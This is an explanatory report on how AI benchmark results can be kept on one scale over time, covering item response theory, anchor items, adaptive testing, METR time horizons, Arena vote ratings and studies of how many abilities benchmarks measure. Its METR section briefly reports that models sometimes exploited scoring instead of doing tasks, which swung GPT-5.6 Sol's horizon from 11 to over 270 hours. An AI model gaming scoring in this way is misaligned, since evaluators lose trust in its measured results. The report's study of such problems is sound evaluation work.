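A pooled scale built from total scores lets an analyst add or drop a whole benchmark, but it doesn't show which of the benchmark's questions still separate models. With results for individual questions, evaluators can replace a few questions at a time, as admissions tests do, and estimate the difficulty of each new one on the old scale, so the scale can stay in use after the original questions are gone. Researchers have tried most of the necessary steps on AI models, but mainly on older benchmarks and not during a real change from a saturated test to its successor.

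### Adding items without moving the scale

The analyst first calibrates the questions by having a panel of models answer all of them, then estimating each model's ability and each question's difficulty. Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) does this with the Rasch model, the simplest IRT model, which gives all questions the same discrimination. The analyst then keeps some of the questions as anchors and holds their difficulties at the estimated values.

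When new questions arrive, the panel answers them too. The anchors have already determined the panel's abilities, so the analyst only has to find the difficulty b that makes the expected number of correct answers equal the actual number:

Σ 1/(1 + exp(−(θₘ − b))) = number of panel models that answer correctly

Here θₘ is the ability of panel model m. Suppose the panel has 40 models, ten each at abilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and 12 of them solve a new item. The equation gives a difficulty of about 3.6, with a standard error of 0.39 logits. A later model that solves half of the items at this difficulty has an ability of 3.6, even if it was never tested on the original anchors.

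That model would solve an original anchor with a difficulty of 0 about 97% of the time, so the anchor provides almost no information about the model's ability. Evaluators can stop giving such items to strong models but should keep them for weaker ones. Li and colleagues applied a stricter rule before calibrating their item banks, dropping items that more than 95% of models solved and items that barely correlated with the models' total scores.

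Adding more new items reduces the effect of their independent errors but not the linking error, which they all share. Across 100 new items, independent errors of 0.39 logits average out to about 0.04. But if the anchors put the whole panel 0.2 logits too high, all 100 difficulties are also 0.2 too high, and so is every model later measured on them.

### Fixed anchors in a growing set of benchmarks

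Testing specialists call this procedure fixed-parameter calibration. The alternative is concurrent calibration, which re-estimates every item and model whenever the test changes. It can correct early mistakes, but published abilities shift, as they do on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Fixing the parameters keeps published abilities stable but also preserves any errors in the first calibration.

In *Growing Pains* (2026), Habba, Itzhak and colleagues compared the two on language models. They used results from 395 models on six benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and the mathematics test GSM8K, and from 428 models on the 57 subjects within MMLU. To simulate new benchmarks arriving over time, they added the benchmarks or subjects one by one in random order.

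At each step they grouped the items by their estimated properties, kept the most typical item in each group as an anchor, and held its parameters fixed from then on. They then estimated each test model's ability from its answers to all the anchors so far and predicted its full score on the newest benchmark. With 100 anchors per benchmark, the predictions were off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average, and a model would need to answer 600 questions across all six benchmarks instead of about 28,900.

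The table shows how well each method preserved the order of the models, as a Spearman correlation with the order from the full tests.

| Set of tests | Questions per test | Simple random sample | Concurrent calibration | Fixed-parameter calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six benchmarks | 25 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Six benchmarks | 100 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Six benchmarks | 200 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
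| MMLU subjects | 10 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| MMLU subjects | 25 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| MMLU subjects | 100 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Fixing the old parameters cost almost nothing in accuracy. With enough questions, however, a random sample did nearly as well without any IRT.

The small errors are weaker evidence for the link than they appear. The anchors include questions from the newest benchmark, so each prediction uses the model's own answers to up to 100 of that benchmark's questions. Those answers could keep the prediction accurate even if the ability scale had drifted. Predicting the new score from the old anchors alone would test the link more directly, as would checking whether anchors added early and anchors added late give the same ability estimate for a model.

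The choice of anchors also matters. When Habba and colleagues instead chose the items with the highest discrimination, the errors were substantially larger because those items covered only a narrow range of difficulty. Anchors for a series of harder tests need to cover a wide range, including items that only the best current models can solve.

### Adaptive testing

Once a bank of items is calibrated, different models can answer different items and still get ability estimates on the same scale. Adaptive testing can therefore choose the items that are most informative about each model. In Li and colleagues' version, the program starts with an ability estimate of 0, gives the model an item of about that difficulty and updates the estimate. It then picks the next item at random from the five most informative ones remaining, updates the estimate again, and repeats this until the standard error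 is small enough. Each model answers between 30 and 500 items.

The method uses fewer items by skipping those that are far too easy or too hard for the model. On HellaSwag, Li and colleagues' strictest setting used 41 of 5,600 items on average. The resulting ability estimates differed from those based on the full bank by 0.157 on average, compared with 0.240 for estimates from 100 random items. Most models lie between −3 and 3 on this scale.

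The same team found that model rankings can agree more closely across related tests when they are based on estimated ability rather than raw scores. The correlation between rankings on MMLU's high-school and college chemistry questions was 0.44 for raw accuracy and 0.90 for estimated ability. This is encouraging for linking tests of different levels, although agreement in rank does not show that a one-unit gain is the same size on both tests.

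Ability also differs from accuracy because it depends on which items a model solves. On WinoGrande, two models that both scored 83.3% had abilities of 1.2 and 0.6. *Position* (2025), a paper on what evaluators mean by capability, warns that such differences are easy to misread if a report doesn't explain that it has changed the definition. Anyone who switches a record from percentages to abilities should therefore recalculate the old results too.

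Hofmann and colleagues tested whether adaptive testing delays saturation. They calibrated six benchmarks on 102 language models and then tested six other models at 61 to 94 points each during training. They measured saturation by the rank correlation between training progress and measured performance, which falls if a model keeps training but its results stop rising. Adaptive testing raised this correlation from 0.48 to 0.76 compared with a method that used 10 fixed items per benchmark, from 0.69 to 0.85 compared with one that used 100, and from 0.88 to 0.97 compared with one that used 460.

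Part of this gain probably comes from less noise, because random fluctuations also lower the correlation. The test also used models still in training, not finished models near the ceiling. Adaptive testing can find the hardest useful items in the bank, but if a model solves all of them, the results still cannot set an upper limit on its ability.

### Generating items at a model's limit

The bank then needs harder items. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proposes a way to generate them on demand, called Dynamic Boundary Evaluation. It tests whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones, follow constraints in instructions, and resist sycophancy, the habit of giving in to a user's mistaken objections.

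For each behaviour, nine reference models attempt every item 40 times. The team keeps an item if at least one of the nine passes it between 20% and 80% of the time, then fixes its difficulty on a Rasch scale. A new model first takes an adaptive test from this bank. If its ability falls outside the range of the reference models, a search program builds new items by adding complications, such as a length limit or a persuasive objection, to simple requests. The program rewards items according to the model's pass rate p:

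reward = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

The reward is highest when the model passes half the time. The nine reference models then attempt the new items, which places those items on the existing scale.

This last step limits how far the scale can extend. If a new model is three logits above the best reference model, the reference model would pass only about twice in 40 attempts on an item that the new model passes half the time. The team's rule for anchors requires at least one reference model to pass the item at least 20% of the time. An item that the new model passes half the time can meet that rule only if the new model is no more than 1.4 logits above the best reference model. Measuring a bigger jump requires stronger reference models, so evaluators would need to add new models to the panel regularly.

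The search may also make the new model look weaker than it is. Most requests are easy for a strong model, so the ones it passes only half the time will often be ones it is unusually bad at. The reference models don't share all of these weaknesses, so their answers make the items look easier than they were for the new model. Humanity's Last Exam has a similar bias because its organisers removed questions that particular models could answer. Evaluators can check for this bias in the search by testing the new model on items generated for other models of similar ability.

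### Predicting scores on a related benchmark

If two benchmarks measure the same skill and their questions are on one scale, a model's ability on the first should predict its score on the second. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) use this relationship to forecast how performance improves with training. They worked with 6,612 saved versions of language models and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks.

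The two-parameter IRT curve gives the model's probability of success on each item in the second benchmark, and the predicted score is the average of these probabilities. In the team's data, ability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The team reports accurate forecasts across benchmarks with the same objective, using 50 questions per benchmark to place a new model on the ability scale.

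The new model doesn't have to take the second benchmark, but other models do, because the prediction depends on having that benchmark's item difficulties on the same scale. The method therefore suits pairs such as ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, the easy and hard parts of one collection of school science questions. It is less suitable for a successor that adds new kinds of task.

Truong and colleagues also get more information from each answer by using the probability that the model gives to the correct option, or its success rate over many attempts, instead of a right-or-wrong score. In a simulation, this cut the number of models needed for calibration by a factor of 30 to 60, so that two were enough. But the simulated models followed the IRT curve with only about one percentage point of noise. Real models have particular strengths and weaknesses, and measuring two models more precisely can't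 show whether an item is hard for models in general. Developers of closed models also often hide these probabilities, so evaluators would have to pay for repeated attempts.

### How a living item bank carries its error forward

The Duolingo English Test keeps one scale while its questions constantly change. Jewsbury and colleagues repeat the link between quarters for each plausible set of item difficulties. If the links vary by 0.1 across these sets, the linked difficulties also vary by 0.1, and the final margins of error include that variation.

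They then average each item's estimates across quarters, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Each quarter's estimate already includes a prediction based on the item's features, so they also correct the average to avoid counting that prediction four times when combining four quarters.

The estimate of average ability in any quarter differed by at most 0.08 units from the estimate in a single analysis of all the data. The margins of error were slightly too small, by about 9% for the difficulty estimates of the items with the fewest responses.

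AI evaluators could adopt the set-by-set linking directly. The averaging is harder to transfer because it assumes that different people take the test each quarter. If the same AI models answer the items in every round, the same quirks affect every round, and treating the rounds as independent would understate the scale's uncertainty.

### Successive benchmarks and divided ones

Most of these studies did not link one generation of benchmarks to the next. Some divided a single benchmark, and others combined tests of about the same age. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) combines MMLU results from two leaderboards, linking them through 22 models that appear on both.

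| Study | What the scale connects | Test takers | A real succession? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Groups of items within each of five benchmarks | More than 3,000 models | No |
| Hofmann and colleagues | Items within each of six benchmarks, on separate scales | 102 models | No |
| Habba and colleagues | Six benchmarks, or 57 subjects within MMLU | 395 and 428 models | Simulated, in random order |
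| Wang and colleagues | A bank of items and harder generated ones | 9 reference models | New items within one test |
| Truong and colleagues | Benchmarks with the same objective | 6,612 saved versions of models | No, related benchmarks |
| *Joint Estimation* | Two leaderboards' results on MMLU | 22 shared models | No |
| Jewsbury and colleagues | Four quarters of a changing item bank | Hundreds of thousands of people each quarter | Yes, but with people |

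None of the AI studies followed a benchmark through saturation to the harder test that replaced it. They show that the calculations work when many models have answered all the items. But with such a replacement, older models would fail most of the new items and newer models would solve nearly all the old items.

Hofmann and colleagues also found that a single scale fitted to all six of their benchmarks worked less well than separate scales. Those benchmarks cover different skills, so the result doesn't rule out a common scale for a benchmark and its direct successor.

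### When anchors leak

Leaked anchors make models look stronger than they are. If a fifth of the anchors have leaked, a model that should solve half the anchors will look about 0.41 logits too strong. If this happens to the whole panel, every new item calibrated on it will look too hard by the same amount. Retiring the leaked anchors later doesn't remove the error, because the new items' fixed difficulties already include it. This is the main disadvantage of fixing parameters permanently.

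Evaluators can look for leakage by keeping some calibrated items private and comparing each model's estimated ability on the public and private anchors. With 100 anchors in each set, a gap of 0.41 logits between the two estimates could be due to chance for one model, but an average gap that large across ten models almost certainly would not be. The two sets need similar content and difficulty, or a real change in skill could look like leakage.

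Li and colleagues tested how well calibrations based on older models work for newer ones, but did not measure leakage itself. They calibrated ARC, a set of science questions, on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. At their strictest setting, the average error in estimated ability was 0.084 when they divided the models at random and 0.126 when they divided them by date. The error in predicted accuracy rose from 3.2 to 4.4 percentage points. Leaving all the Mixtral models, a family with a different internal design, out of the calibration raised this error by the same amount. The larger errors for later models could therefore come from new designs as well as from exposure to the questions.

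### Items that favour some model families

An item can be easier for one family of models than for another even when their overall abilities are equal. Testing specialists call this differential item functioning. In linking, if one family dominated the panel, the estimated difficulty of such an item would be wrong for the other families.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for the effect in the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi model families. They divided the models into two groups with no owners in common. In one group, they found the half of the items on which the families differed least after adjusting for ability. They then scored the other group on those items alone, keeping the original mix of topics and difficulty.

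The overall rankings barely changed, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all comparisons between families reversed. The table covers pairs from different families whose original scores were within one percentage point of each other. The last column gives the typical result for random sets with the same number of items and a similar mix.

| Benchmark | Pairs reversed on the selected items | Pairs reversed on random items |
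|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On four of the five benchmarks, the choice of items therefore often decided which of two closely matched models ranked higher. Part of the effect is unrelated to model family, because closely matched models from the same family also switched order about 10 points more often than they did on random items. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks, so a simple correction in favour of one family would not work.

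The selected items are not necessarily better. Zheng and Yang inferred the families from the models' names, and their adjustment may have missed some real differences in skill. The results suggest that changing the anchors in a long-term record could reorder close competitors but leave large gaps between generations mostly intact.

### Small panels of related models

Calibration needs a varied panel, and a new frontier benchmark rarely has one. On their six benchmarks, Habba and colleagues got unstable results with 25 reference models and needed about 100 for reliable ones, although 25 were enough for the MMLU subjects. If most of those 100 models score near zero on a much harder test, they add little to the estimates of its difficulty. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that item parameters depend on the models in the panel, and that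 IRT can't predict results on items that no panel has answered.

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of fitting IRT models, using simulated data based on six benchmarks and 18,000 combinations of conditions. Traditional methods could be too slow to use on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few AI models or their abilities were not normally distributed. Frontier models are few and often close in ability, so both conditions are likely where linking a new benchmark to an old one matters most.

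A large panel can also be less varied than it looks. Zheng and Yang had complete results for between 1,823 and 5,000 models per benchmark, but choosing one model per owner and family left only 204 to 673, all from five families.

More complicated IRT models need even more data. Li and colleagues checked an earlier method that estimated up to 15 separate abilities from 395 AI models and found that it fitted the answers very poorly. An evaluator with a few dozen AI models should probably start with a simple IRT model and report how well it fits.

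### New skills and changed harnesses

Harder questions may require skills that the old ones did not. One response is to estimate several abilities at once, as Habba and colleagues do. Ai2, a research institute, has developed BenchMIRT to separate the capabilities that a single benchmark mixes together. But old anchor questions can link only the abilities they measure. If a new test adds long-term planning and none of the old questions required it, the planning scale has to start from the new test.

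The harness adds another source of error. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends treating the combination of model and harness as the test taker in agent benchmarks, because the harness affects how the agent searches, uses tools and recovers from mistakes. A model run with different harnesses on two tests therefore counts as two test takers, and its results cannot link the tests without an adjustment.

*Joint Estimation* shows how easily this condition can fail. It takes its MMLU results from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and Stanford's HELM, which used different procedures, but it estimates a single ability per subject for each of the 22 models tested by both. This puts closed models that only HELM had tested, including a version of GPT-4, on the same scale as the open ones. The paper acknowledges that the different procedures may violate the assumption behind the link. Running some of the shared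 models under both procedures would show how large the error is.

### The missing item-level results

All these methods need data on which items each model got right, but developers usually publish only total scores. Researchers have therefore relied on a few public archives. Li, Hofmann, Habba and their colleagues all used data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, as did *Joint Estimation*. The leaderboard, which Hugging Face has since archived, covers old benchmarks and open models, so these studies provide little evidence about agents or the best closed models.

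*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish item-level results in a common format. It uses a collection called OpenEval to show how researchers can find items that don't work as intended and check whether a benchmark measures only a coherent skill or also reflects formatting quirks and leaked answers.

To be usable for linking, a record would also need the exact version of each item and model, the harness, the limits on time and compute, and the result of each attempt. Corrected questions and changed harnesses can distort a link.

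Agent benchmarks already have some usable data. Stanford AIMS Lab lists results for 128 combinations of model and harness on the 89 tasks in one version of Terminal-Bench. Any task that stayed the same in a later version could be an anchor if evaluators also publish task-level results for that version. They can keep the tasks private by giving each one a permanent code and publishing only the code and the result. Outside researchers could then calibrate the items and check the link, although they would still need to see the questions to find out why an item produced unusual results.

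## Scales built on human working time and on head-to-head votes

The methods so far link two tests through shared models or items. Two widely quoted scales seem to work without such links. METR expresses a model's ability in minutes of skilled human work, so any task that METR can time people on fits on the scale. Arena, the voting website formerly called Chatbot Arena, rates models by how often people prefer their answers, so it has no fixed set of questions for models to saturate.

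### From human minutes to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is four hours. Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits an S-curve to the results:

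P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the amount by which the logit of success falls each time the task length doubles. This is the two-parameter IRT curve with log₂ h as the ability and log₂ t as the difficulty. METR gets the difficulty by timing people, whereas ordinary IRT estimates it from the models' answers.

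Setting P to 80% gives the stricter horizon that METR also reports:

80% horizon = h / 2^(1.386/β)

For Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon on METR's first task set was 4 hours 49 minutes and the 80% horizon was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The two horizons are 3.4 doublings apart, so β is about 0.41, and the curve gives these predictions:

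| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The choice of success rate can change how models compare. Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. METR does not report a 99% horizon because that would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

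Human working time suits a long-term record because a new task's difficulty can be stated in minutes before any model attempts it. Fixed-parameter calibration needs a panel of models to attempt each new item first. With human times, designers could in principle replace every task and continue the same series. The scale also covers a wide range. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts GPT-2 at about two seconds and GPT-5 at about three hours, a ratio of about 5,400.

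METR's change of tasks in January 2026 was a partial test of this idea. If minutes were a perfect common unit, new tasks would change the horizons only by chance. METR reported that the new estimates generally lay within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals were wide. Costa found a slope above 1 between the versions, which suggests that the changes were not due to chance alone.

### Saturation without a maximum score

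A time horizon has no upper limit, but METR can measure it only with tasks of limited length. Lee reports that the hardest tasks in METR's set take people about 30 hours, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 take 16 hours or longer. When a model passes most of the long tasks, METR has few failures from which to estimate the model's limit.

Saturation pushes scores together on an ordinary benchmark, but it widens the margin of error on time-horizon estimates. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling every four months, that interval spans about 15 months of progress. METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added that result in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable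 with its current tasks.

Estimates now depend heavily on single tasks. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours. Only new tasks would add much information, because repeated runs on the same task often give the same result. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed every attempt on about a third, failed every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

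Modelling choices matter more near the limit too. In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its regularisation (the penalty on extreme values) that had made its curves too shallow. Suppose a model passes 70% of four-hour tasks and there are few longer ones. The curve crosses 50% at 10.6 hours with a β of 0.6, but at about 13 hours with a β of 0.5, because a shallower curve falls more slowly. If the set had plenty of tasks near the crossing point, the data would determine that point and the slope would hardly matter. This explains why the correction had a smaller effect on earlier language models, and why METR warns that results are becoming more sensitive to the analysis as the tasks saturate.

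Cheating adds an uncertainty that better curve fitting can't remove. METR searches for attempts in which a model exploited the scoring instead of doing the task, and several people review the suspicious ones. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, a gap equal to a year and a half of progress at the same rate of doubling.

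Reporting the 80% horizon delays saturation. If future models had the same slope as Opus 4.5, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of about 90 minutes, well below the longest tasks. However, the 80% horizon is more sensitive to faulty tasks. If a tenth of the tasks are impossible, a model has to pass 89% of the others to reach 80% overall.

### Longer tasks with estimated times

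Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so by Lee's calculation one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Few experienced programmers could take a month off work to do it.

METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

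These results extend the record past 16 hours, but they make it depend on estimates of how long work would take. METR had already used estimates for some tasks without reliable human times. Estimates now matter most for the strongest models.

An error that multiplies every task's estimated time by the same factor would leave the doubling time unchanged, but an error that grows with task length would change it. Suppose the estimates are right for one-hour tasks but twice as long as they should be for tasks that really take 32 hours. Moving from one hour to 32 is five doublings of real work, but it would be six on METR's scale. A true doubling time of 4.3 months would then appear as 3.6 months. The current figure could therefore partly reflect this kind of bias, although nothing so far shows that the estimates have it.

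Some of the new tasks don't fit naturally on a scale of minutes. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers judged none useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Success on such tasks depends on the judges' standards, and the difficulty may not come from the working time required.

### Whether the human times are right

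Measured times also contain errors. METR ignores failed attempts when it calculates a task's length. If two people finish in four hours and a third gives up after ten, the length is still four hours, which is probably too short. METR thinks its times are more likely to be too long, because the people it hires know less about a project than the professionals who normally work on it. These errors run in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

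ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to see how much such problems matter:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on horizons |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Confidence intervals 14% wider |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Horizons 28% to 47% longer |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people | Horizons up to 2.3 times longer or shorter |

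The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the growth rate is much more reliable than the number of hours estimated for any model. The growth estimate could still be too low if METR assigned its best people to the hardest tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check whether this happened.

The sample of people matters for the same reason. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR relied on a very small, unrepresentative group from its own circles. A faster or slower group would mostly shift all the horizons together, so the objection weakens the claim that a model can do "five-hour tasks" more than it weakens the trend.

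### Whether a minute always means the same difficulty

Even with accurate times, minutes would not be an even scale of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. It fitted a line that could bend where the data required it to results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. The relationship was close to straight for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

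A 30-minute task is therefore not much harder for AI than a two-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains and look equal on METR's chart. The leading models crossed the flat stretch between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so part of the growth in horizons over those two years probably reflects the tasks rather than a faster rise in ability. Fithian's version also predicted results better on held-out data. He recommends publishing plots of the relationship alongside the horizons, especially for new sets of longer tasks.

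METR also found very different horizons in other fields, despite similar exponential growth, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Its figures mostly describe self-contained tasks that software can mark. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered most for leading models at the time, and that most of them involved cybersecurity or machine learning. A developer that trained heavily on those two skills could raise its horizon without a similar gain in other skills.

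OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents, working on their own, completed 46% of everyday research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A logistic curve through the midpoints of those two ranges crosses 50% at a little over two hours, far below the working week reported for Astra. The comparison is rough because OpenAI estimated the human times and the tasks came from ongoing projects. Success also varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that runs trained models, though differences in task length may explain part of that gap.

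Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that METR's chart badly overstates the real work AI can do. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs, so the gap in level is not surprising. More important for tracking progress, Naam claims that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. A constant gap would not affect the growth rate, but a widening one would mean that METR's scale exaggerates progress in ordinary research. Five months of one company's estimates are too little to establish whether the gap is widening.

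Other evidence on horizons is scarce. In Costa's audit, 52 of 71 quantitative results came from METR's task set, so they share any error in it. The strong correlation between horizons and pooled benchmark scores offers some support, but it cannot show that equal steps on one scale correspond to equal steps on the other.

### Ratings from votes

Arena's visitors write the prompts themselves and vote without knowing which two models they are comparing. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for turning paired comparisons into ratings, assumes that

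P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

where R is a model's rating. This is again the S-curve from IRT, with the rival model in place of the test item. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of votes, 200 points means 76%, and 400 points means 91%. As on an IRT scale, only differences count.

The program chooses the ratings that best fit all the votes, so it can compare models that were never paired. Suppose model B wins 76% of its votes against an older model A, and a newer model C wins 64% against B. B is then 200 points above A and C is 100 above B, so C is 300 points above A and should win about 85% of votes against it. B links A and C as a common model links two tests. With 1,000 votes in each pairing, the estimated lead of C over A has a standard error of about 17 points.

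A scale built on head-to-head votes has no ceiling, because a model that beats all its current rivals will still be compared with newer ones, which can rate higher. No one has to write harder questions to extend the scale.

### What changes behind the ratings

However, the prompts and voters change over time. Costa describes Arena as measuring perceived usefulness under "a changing prompt population". In the example, B's lead over A came from the prompts people wrote when both models were current. If later visitors ask harder questions and B would win 85% of those, its lead is 300 points instead of 200. A rating for C that relies on the old votes adds a gap measured on easy prompts to a gap measured on hard ones. This is similar to anchor items changing in difficulty, except that no published list shows which items changed.

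Voters may also stop seeing differences between strong models. Suppose the better of two models wins 90% of votes on hard prompts, while on easy prompts both answer well and people choose at random:

| Share of easy prompts | Better model's share of votes | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 382 |
| 50% | 70% | 147 |
| 90% | 54% | 28 |

The same two models appear in every row. As models improve, more of people's prompts become easy for both, so ratings can bunch together even though there is no maximum score. The narrowing among Arena's top four models that Stanford HAI reported may therefore come partly from easy prompts and not only from closer abilities, and it's impossible to tell from Arena's votes alone how much each contributes.

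Style affects votes too. If the longer of two equally good answers wins 55% of the time, length alone is worth 35 points, more than the gap of under 25 points between those four models in March 2026. Arena publishes ratings that correct for length and formatting, using a formula of this kind:

logit P(A beats B) = (θ_A − θ_B) + γ × (difference in style)

Here θ is a model's strength on the logit scale and γ is the effect of style, which the program estimates from the votes. The correction covers only features that Arena measures, so the effects of tone or flattery may remain. It can also remove too much, since a longer answer is sometimes more useful. Developers can tune models for voters' preferences. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, optimised for conversation, that differed from the model it released.

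Finally, a rating isn't tied to specific tasks. A 100-point lead shows how often people prefer one model to another, but not whether either can repair a program or check a proof. A model could gain 100 points by giving clearer answers to questions that its predecessor already got right.

### What each scale holds constant

| | Time horizon | Head-to-head rating |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Minutes of human work | Odds of winning a vote |
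| Held constant | Tasks and human times within one version | The formula that turns votes into ratings |
| Free to change | Tasks between versions, the people timed, the share of estimated times, harnesses and rules on cheating | Voters, prompts, opponents and tastes in style |
| Link between generations | Human times | Votes on models that overlap in time |
| Effect of very strong models | Wider margins of error, especially upward | Smaller gaps between ratings |
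| Meaning of a result | The length of certain kinds of task that a model passes half the time | How often people prefer one model to another |

The time horizon is the better basis for a long record because METR can publish its tasks' lengths and results, which lets other people recalculate the trend. Its weakness is that a growing share of the task times are estimates, which METR could check by paying people to complete a few of the longest tasks. Arena could measure its drift by showing today's voters some answers that old models gave to old prompts. A change in the winners would show that voters' tastes have changed. Arena could then run the same models on today's prompts to see how much the prompts have changed.

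## Statistical tests of whether one number is enough

Any long linked series assumes that the old and new tests measure the same thing, so that one number per model is enough. It also assumes that equal steps on the scale mean equal amounts of progress. Researchers can partly check the first assumption with benchmark scores, but the scores provide much less evidence about the second.

### One strong dimension and a weaker second

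Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even in different subjects. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

Researchers often use principal component analysis to find out how many separate abilities account for such correlations. It finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second, uncorrelated combination that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. Factor analysis is similar but uses only the variation that benchmarks share.

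Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied both methods to the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. The main analysis covered 96 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, with scores on all 12 benchmarks. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation and the second for about 8%. In random data of the same size, the second component exceeds 13% only one time in 20. The observed second component is below that threshold, so the usual rule keeps only the first.

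Four of the 12 benchmarks test professional work or the use of tools, and Zhu tested whether they measure something separate. They do not by the usual rule, but when he predicted each of the four from the other 11 benchmarks, three factors did slightly better than a simple average, accounting for 81% of the variation in the held-out scores rather than 77%.

The results differ because the tests require different amounts of evidence. A second ability can be too weak to stand out from random data and still improve predictions a little. The improvement was about as large for the other eight benchmarks, so the extra information was not specific to professional work. The improvement also depended on the prediction method. The simple average did better with methods based on decision trees, although those methods were less accurate overall.

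Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Their table was much larger but emptier, with only 23% of its cells filled. They hid some of the scores and predicted them from the rest, using different numbers of dimensions. The predictions were most accurate with two dimensions.

They also analysed smaller tables with no missing values, in which two components accounted for more than 90% of the variation. This is weaker evidence, because the table with 13 benchmarks covered only six models. Six models can differ from their average in at most five independent ways, so two components would capture much of the variation in almost any data.

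The first dimension ranked models by general strength, and all 133 benchmarks loaded on it in the same direction. The second had coding and long documents at one end, and competition mathematics and web research at the other. This contrast may partly reflect the age of the tests, since the mathematics end includes contests from 2026 and the coding end includes older programming tests.

Earlier studies summarised by Zhu disagree even more about the number of dimensions. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one general factor, Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three, and Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight.

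| Study | Models | Tests | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 1 by the usual rule, though 3 predict slightly better |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 | 133 | 2 |
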